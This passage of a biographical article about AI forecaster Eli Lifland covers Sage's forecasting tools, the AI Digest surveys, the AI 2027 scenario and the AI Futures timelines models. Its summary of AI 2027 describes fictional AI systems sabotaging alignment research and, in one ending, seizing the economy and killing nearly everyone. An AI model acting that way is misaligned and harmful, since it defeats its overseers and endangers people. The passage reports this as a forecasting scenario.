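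Some examples supported Gooen's side. During the pandemic, forecasters on Metaculus supplied predictions to the Virginia Department of Health, though Lifland could not tell how much these affected its decisions. He and Yagudin had also noted that Metaculus forecasts alerted at least one person in Ukraine to evacuate in 2022. After talking to Gooen, Lifland conceded that some of his own arguments had been weak. He agreed, for instance, that making forecasts forces people to think hard about what is coming, which helps them interpret events when they happen.

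By mid-2024, Lifland was also helping to decide on grants as a guest fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk.

### Sage's later tools

Later in 2022, after its pilot, Sage began making tools to help people put numbers on their beliefs. The first two, mostly written by Ho, appeared on a site called Quantified Intuitions. One is a calibration game in which players answer factual questions, say how confident they are, and see their results immediately. Each question comes up only once, so players practise judging their own uncertainty instead of memorising answers. The other, Pastcasting, uses forecasting questions that have already been resolved, so forecasters who don't know the outcomes can get a score at once instead of waiting months.

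Adam Binksmith joined Sage full time in February 2023 and then took over running it day to day. Sage launched Fatebook, a website for recording personal predictions, that July. A user enters a question and a probability, and Fatebook emails a reminder when it is time to mark the question yes, no or ambiguous. It also tracks the user's Brier score and calibration over time. Predictions are private by default, so people can forecast their own plans as well as world events. Later funding included $550,000 for Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions, according to Open Philanthropy's *Sage software tools for forecasting*.

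Sage also turned to explaining AI to the public. It publishes AI Digest, a site with interactive explainers and demonstrations of what AI systems can do. It builds the AI Village, where AI agents with their own computers work on open-ended goals while the public watches. The AI Futures Project still lists Lifland as an adviser to Sage.

### The 2025 and 2026 surveys

In November 2024 Open Philanthropy gave Sage a $7,275 contract for a set of forecasting questions about AI in 2025. Lifland led the work, according to Good Ventures' *Sage — AI 2025 Forecasting Questions*. AI Digest ran a public survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents.

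The people AI Digest had recruited, mainly through its newsletter and the social network X, were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Most were fairly early in their careers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

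AI Digest asked for forecasts of five benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue, public concern and four risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results.

| End of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (an engineer's reference solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
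| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

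Respondents did well on most of the benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half and expected public concern to rise much more than it did. The FrontierMath result somewhat overstates their foresight. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. About two thirds of the people on the final leaderboard answered after the announcement.

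The median respondent correctly thought OpenAI would probably raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting autonomously, but gave only a 30% chance to a "high" rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave that question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system, but it resolved as a yes in the final results. Epoch AI explains that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard, which included giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. OpenAI stopped rating persuasion, the fourth risk.

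The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* treats the accuracy of the benchmark forecasts as a naive sign that AI is on track for human-level machine intelligence in about 2030. But respondents who expected it after 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected it sooner, so the results don't favour either group. People can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what those scores mean. According to Epoch AI, disagreement over their meaning is a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades.

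Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how each question resolved, so he kept his own entry anonymous and his rank is not public. Among his colleagues, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413 and Kokotajlo 41st.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and also includes "uplift", the boost AI gives to people's work. Its questions concern the whole of 2026, so the full results are still to come.

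## The AI Futures Project, 2024 to December 2026

In early 2024 Lifland joined the first round of the Astra fellowship, in which Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, pairs people entering AI safety research with mentors. There he and Romeo Dean, who specialises in AI chips, first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI. In 2021 Kokotajlo had written *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast that proved right on many points. During the fellowship Lifland began drafting the scenario that became *AI 2027*.

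Accounts differ on who founded the AI Futures Project. In Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, Lifland and Dean write that "After Astra, we also co-founded the AI Futures Project together." In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander names only Kokotajlo, writing that he founded the project after breaking with OpenAI in mid-2024. The project's team page lists Kokotajlo as executive director and Lifland as a research lead, but doesn't call anyone a founder. Kokotajlo may have started the organisation with Lifland and Dean, with whom he was already working, in which case both accounts are true. Together they suggest that it dates from mid-2024 or soon after, though neither gives an exact date. Its original name was Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc.

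### AI 2027 and its authors

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI agents that are increasingly good at coding. By early 2027 the agents can do nearly all of the company's programming, and China steals its leading model. The systems then take over AI research, with each generation speeding up work on the next, and reach superintelligence by the end of the year. Meanwhile, staff find signs that the systems are sabotaging alignment research, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain races on, and the misaligned systems gain control of the economy and kill nearly everyone in 2030, once robots and factories can keep running without people. In the other, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and its systems turn out to be aligned, though power may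 end up in very few hands.

The authors thought the race ending was more likely. They included the second ending partly to avoid seeming more certain of disaster than they were. Lifland told AXRP that they also tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment took longer than a few months, but couldn't find a plausible way for governments to allow that much time. He puts the chance that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone at under 50%, because keeping people alive would take very little of its resources.

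Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, who provided the overall vision and much of the main storyline. Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, joined in mid-2024 and did much of the later drafting. This gave Lifland more time to work on the supplements, especially the forecasts of AI timelines and of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding people. Dean worked part time on the computing and security forecasts. Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others, but he rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging. Lifland thinks the rewrites probably contributed a lot to the project's success.

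When work on AI 2027 began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AGI. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept 2027 because it was still close to the single most likely year, and because changing it would have meant a lot of rewriting. For the same reason, the timelines and takeoff forecasts mostly explained the team's reasoning rather than determining the plot.

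### The first timelines forecast and its critics

The forecast was for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI as useful to a leading AI company as 30 copies of each of its programmers, all working 30 times as fast. Lifland relied heavily on the "time horizon", a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Lifland extrapolated its growth, estimated what horizon a superhuman coder would need, and adjusted for factors such as AI speeding up its own development.

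The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes as long as the last, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower. In the faster case, he assumed that each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before. If the first takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r of the previous one, the total time for infinitely many doublings is:

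Total time = T / (1 − r)

With a first doubling of six months and r = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after five years. With r = 0.8 it takes two and a half years, and with r = 0.99, fifty. The formula doesn't include the current horizon, and the horizon a superhuman coder needs makes little difference once the doublings become very short.

Lifland argues that growth should eventually speed up, because an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. He also thinks that someone who can complete a hundred-year project needs few new skills for a five-hundred-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many. These arguments support some acceleration but give little indication of how much. He later described the choice of 0.9 as crude. When his interviewer suggested that different intuitions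 could fit the past data and put the date in 2045, Lifland called this an unavoidable problem until people agree on a trend to extrapolate.

Peter Johnson was the first critic to alert Lifland to faults in the forecast. The blogger titotal then published a fuller critique, which stressed how much the forecast depended on the acceleration it assumed. Lifland accepted some of their points and changed the model.

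The mistake he explains most fully is the forecast's assumption that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast. The easiest improvements come first, so by the time AI doubles researchers' output, each further gain takes more work. An AI that would speed up today's research a millionfold would achieve almost nothing if algorithms were already close to their limit. The model left this out, so its estimate of the time until full coding automation was too short.

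The separate takeoff forecast avoided this mistake. It estimated how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided by the speed-up AI would provide at that stage. Lifland recalled, for example, that people might need three years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, or about seven months if AI made the work five times as fast. The weak point was the time for people working alone, which was hard to ask anyone about and came largely from Kokotajlo's estimates and Lifland's rough extensions of them.

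Lifland did not accept all of titotal's technical objections. He also rejected nearly all of the arguments that this kind of forecasting has little value, and thought the critique too dismissive overall. The critique's technical points can be right even if its dismissal of this kind of forecasting is wrong. The model's two variants gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland had not fully trusted the model and published a personal median of 2030 to allow for mistakes and missing factors.

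### The AI Futures Model

On 31 December 2025 the project replaced both forecasts with one simulation, the AI Futures Model. Lifland and Brendan Halstead, a mathematics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, are lead authors. The model starts from estimates of the leading company's computing power and research workforce. It gives dates for three main milestones:

- **Automated coder:** a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is easier to reach than the old superhuman coder.
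- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The team uses this as its definition of AGI.
- **Superintelligence:** an AI whose lead over the best person is twice as large as the best person's lead over the median person.

For the period before an automated coder exists, the model tracks "effective compute", the computing power used to train the leading AI, adjusted upwards for better algorithms and data. Its first version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. Lifland now put a 90% probability on time horizons growing faster than exponentially, with a wide range for how much faster. To set that range, he first estimated how hard various jumps in task length would be, without seeing what numbers his answers implied.

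Coding alone can speed up research only so much, because every experiment uses scarce computing power. Once coding is automated, the model therefore relies more on "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and interpreting them. Doubling an AI's taste has the same effect as running twice as many experiments. Better taste makes AI software more efficient, and more efficient software improves taste further. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on two numbers:

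- **M:** if software becomes ten times as efficient, the rate of research effort rises by a factor of 10^M.
- **β (beta):** making software ten times as efficient requires the total research done so far to grow by a factor of 10^β.

Each tenfold gain in efficiency then takes 10^(β − M) times as long as the previous one. If β is 2 and M is 1, each gain takes ten times as long as the last, so progress slows down. If M is 3 instead, each gain takes a tenth as long, which leads to an intelligence explosion. The team estimates β from past progress in AI. It estimates M from surveys on how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, and from evidence on how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other fields. Lifland says both parts of M are very uncertain.

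The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full coding automation about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it predicts less help from AI before that point. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that the conclusions hold up fairly well in a much simpler model. The two main uncertainties it lists are the measurement of algorithmic progress and the link between effective compute and the share of real tasks AI can automate. The simpler model still has to make assumptions about both, so its agreement with the AI Futures Model can't resolve them.

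### Lifland's forecasts since 2024

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records Lifland's median dates up to January 2026 and his reasons for changing them. The April 2026 row comes from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Its AGI date is calculated from the update's statement that the medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

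| Date of forecast | Coding milestone | AGI | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | – | 2038 | Probably faster progress than he had expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 | Partly time spent around people with earlier dates |
| December 2024 | – | 2032 | Early versions of the first model, and high scores on research tasks |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, 2030 | 2031 | The finished first model |
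| July 2025 | – | 2033 | Corrections to that model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | – | 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model |
| January 2026 | Automated coder, early 2032 | January 2035 | The AI Futures Model, with his own adjustments |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, mid-2030 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in AI coding |

In 2021 Lifland discounted early dates because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them. In 2024 he moved his own date earlier, partly because he was spending time with such people. His forecast is therefore not fully independent of theirs, though they may have given him good arguments.

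In the AXRP interview, released in August 2026, he gave later dates of about 2032 for an automated coder, 2035 for AGI and 2036 for superintelligence. But he had recorded it months earlier and said then that he might soon make the first two dates earlier. He also warned against subtracting one median from another to estimate the time between milestones. His medians for an automated coder and AGI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years, because both forecasts include a small chance of very long delays. He gave roughly a 20% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027, and a 25% chance of one arriving around 2040 or later.

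In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast, but some of their numbers were Lifland's. The model's website showed results from Lifland's settings by default because he was its first author. A note beside the graphs explained this, but Kokotajlo was better known and journalists assumed the dates were his. The site now shows Kokotajlo's settings first. *The Guardian* and others also compared 2027, which had been given as the most likely year, with the new model's output, although these are different kinds of estimate. Kokotajlo's actual AGI median had moved from 2028 to December 2030. Lifland told AXRP that his own forecasts had moved one to three years later, but the project recorded a shift of about three and a half years for AGI.

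In the newest forecast, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved the team's dates only slightly earlier, so Lifland's current medians are still around 2030 for an automated coder and 2033 for AGI. They also clarified that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a government deliberately slowing it down.

The August update reduced the model's dependence on time horizons. One new method uses AI companies' revenue. The method the team trusts most uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the doubling takes five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts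 the automated coder at about May 2028. Lifland thinks the doubling time is longer. At eight months, the same calculation gives mid-2029.

Estimates of current uplift vary widely. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2 but thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to join the study. A survey of Anthropic staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4. A survey seven months earlier gave 1.25, but the two are hard to compare because the earlier figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay Kokotajlo's date by only about a year, because each doubling adds the same number of months.

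All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which the team found somewhat encouraging. In Lifland's case, this is weaker evidence than it looks because he had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own uplift settings. The team otherwise tried not to look at results first.

Lifland still adds time to the model's date for an automated coder, because the model may contain mistakes or underestimate shortages of training data. After that milestone, he expects faster progress than the model predicts, since it leaves out AI's effect on chip research, chip production and the wider economy. He also added time to the first model's date for a superhuman coder, December 2028, and his own date of 2030 now looks better to him. He adds less this time because the team has tested the new model more thoroughly.

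Lifland and Kokotajlo share a model and most of their evidence, but Lifland's forecasts remain years later. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland guessed that, apart from the model's settings, they differed mainly in intuition. He wrote that progress in coding agents made Kokotajlo expect an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while his own "vibes" pointed to a later date. When a reader of the August update noted that the two men's forecasts had not converged, Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

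The team also compares real events with *AI 2027*. In August it estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures used. The scenario had China bringing its AI companies together in a national effort by mid-2026, which was too early. Its largest numerical error was greatly overestimating how much public concern about AI would rise.

### AI 2040 and his work in late 2026

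The project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. Larsen was the lead author, with Lifland, Kokotajlo, Dean, Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt as co-authors. *Plan A* describes what they want the US government to do, whereas *AI 2027* describes what its authors thought might happen. In *Plan A*, countries coordinate to greatly slow the intelligence explosion.

*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) argues that most proposals for managing advanced AI are too abstract for anyone to see their trade-offs or hidden contradictions. Writing a proposal as a scenario requires deciding what each rule would be and how governments and companies would respond. Lifland gave AXRP much the same reason for the project while the team was still working on it. He described the good ending of *AI 2027* as barely getting by, and said the new scenario would show what he and his colleagues thought would give a very high chance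 of success. Even a detailed scenario can't show that governments would agree to the plan.

The project also used his forecasting work in its policy research. For *Plan A*, the team extended the AI Futures Model to simulate the leading company's training runs, so the model can estimate how limits on computing power would slow progress. The change also lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs, because a company has to train a new AI system before it can benefit from better algorithms. On 5 August the project published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American AI regulation, with Lifland as first author.

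In December 2026 Lifland and Larsen are both research leads at the AI Futures Project, and Lifland still advises Sage. Kokotajlo is executive director, Dean and Halstead are researchers, Lauren Mangla is managing director, and Nicole Sanna is chief of staff. The project's team page listed Jonas Vollmer as chief operating officer in February and Miles Kodama, a co-author of the August proposals, among the core staff in September. Neither is on the December page. Most of the project's money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, and one major individual donor not named on the page.

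Lifland also mentors people entering the field. He mentored in the project's stream at MATS in the winter 2026 round, where suggested projects included writing alternative branches of *AI 2027*. Few outsiders had written alternatives as good as he had hoped. Constellation named him as a mentor for the January 2026 round of Astra, the programme where he first worked with Kokotajlo. It again recruited mentors from the AI Futures Project for the current strategy and governance round, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, so he may well be mentoring in that round.
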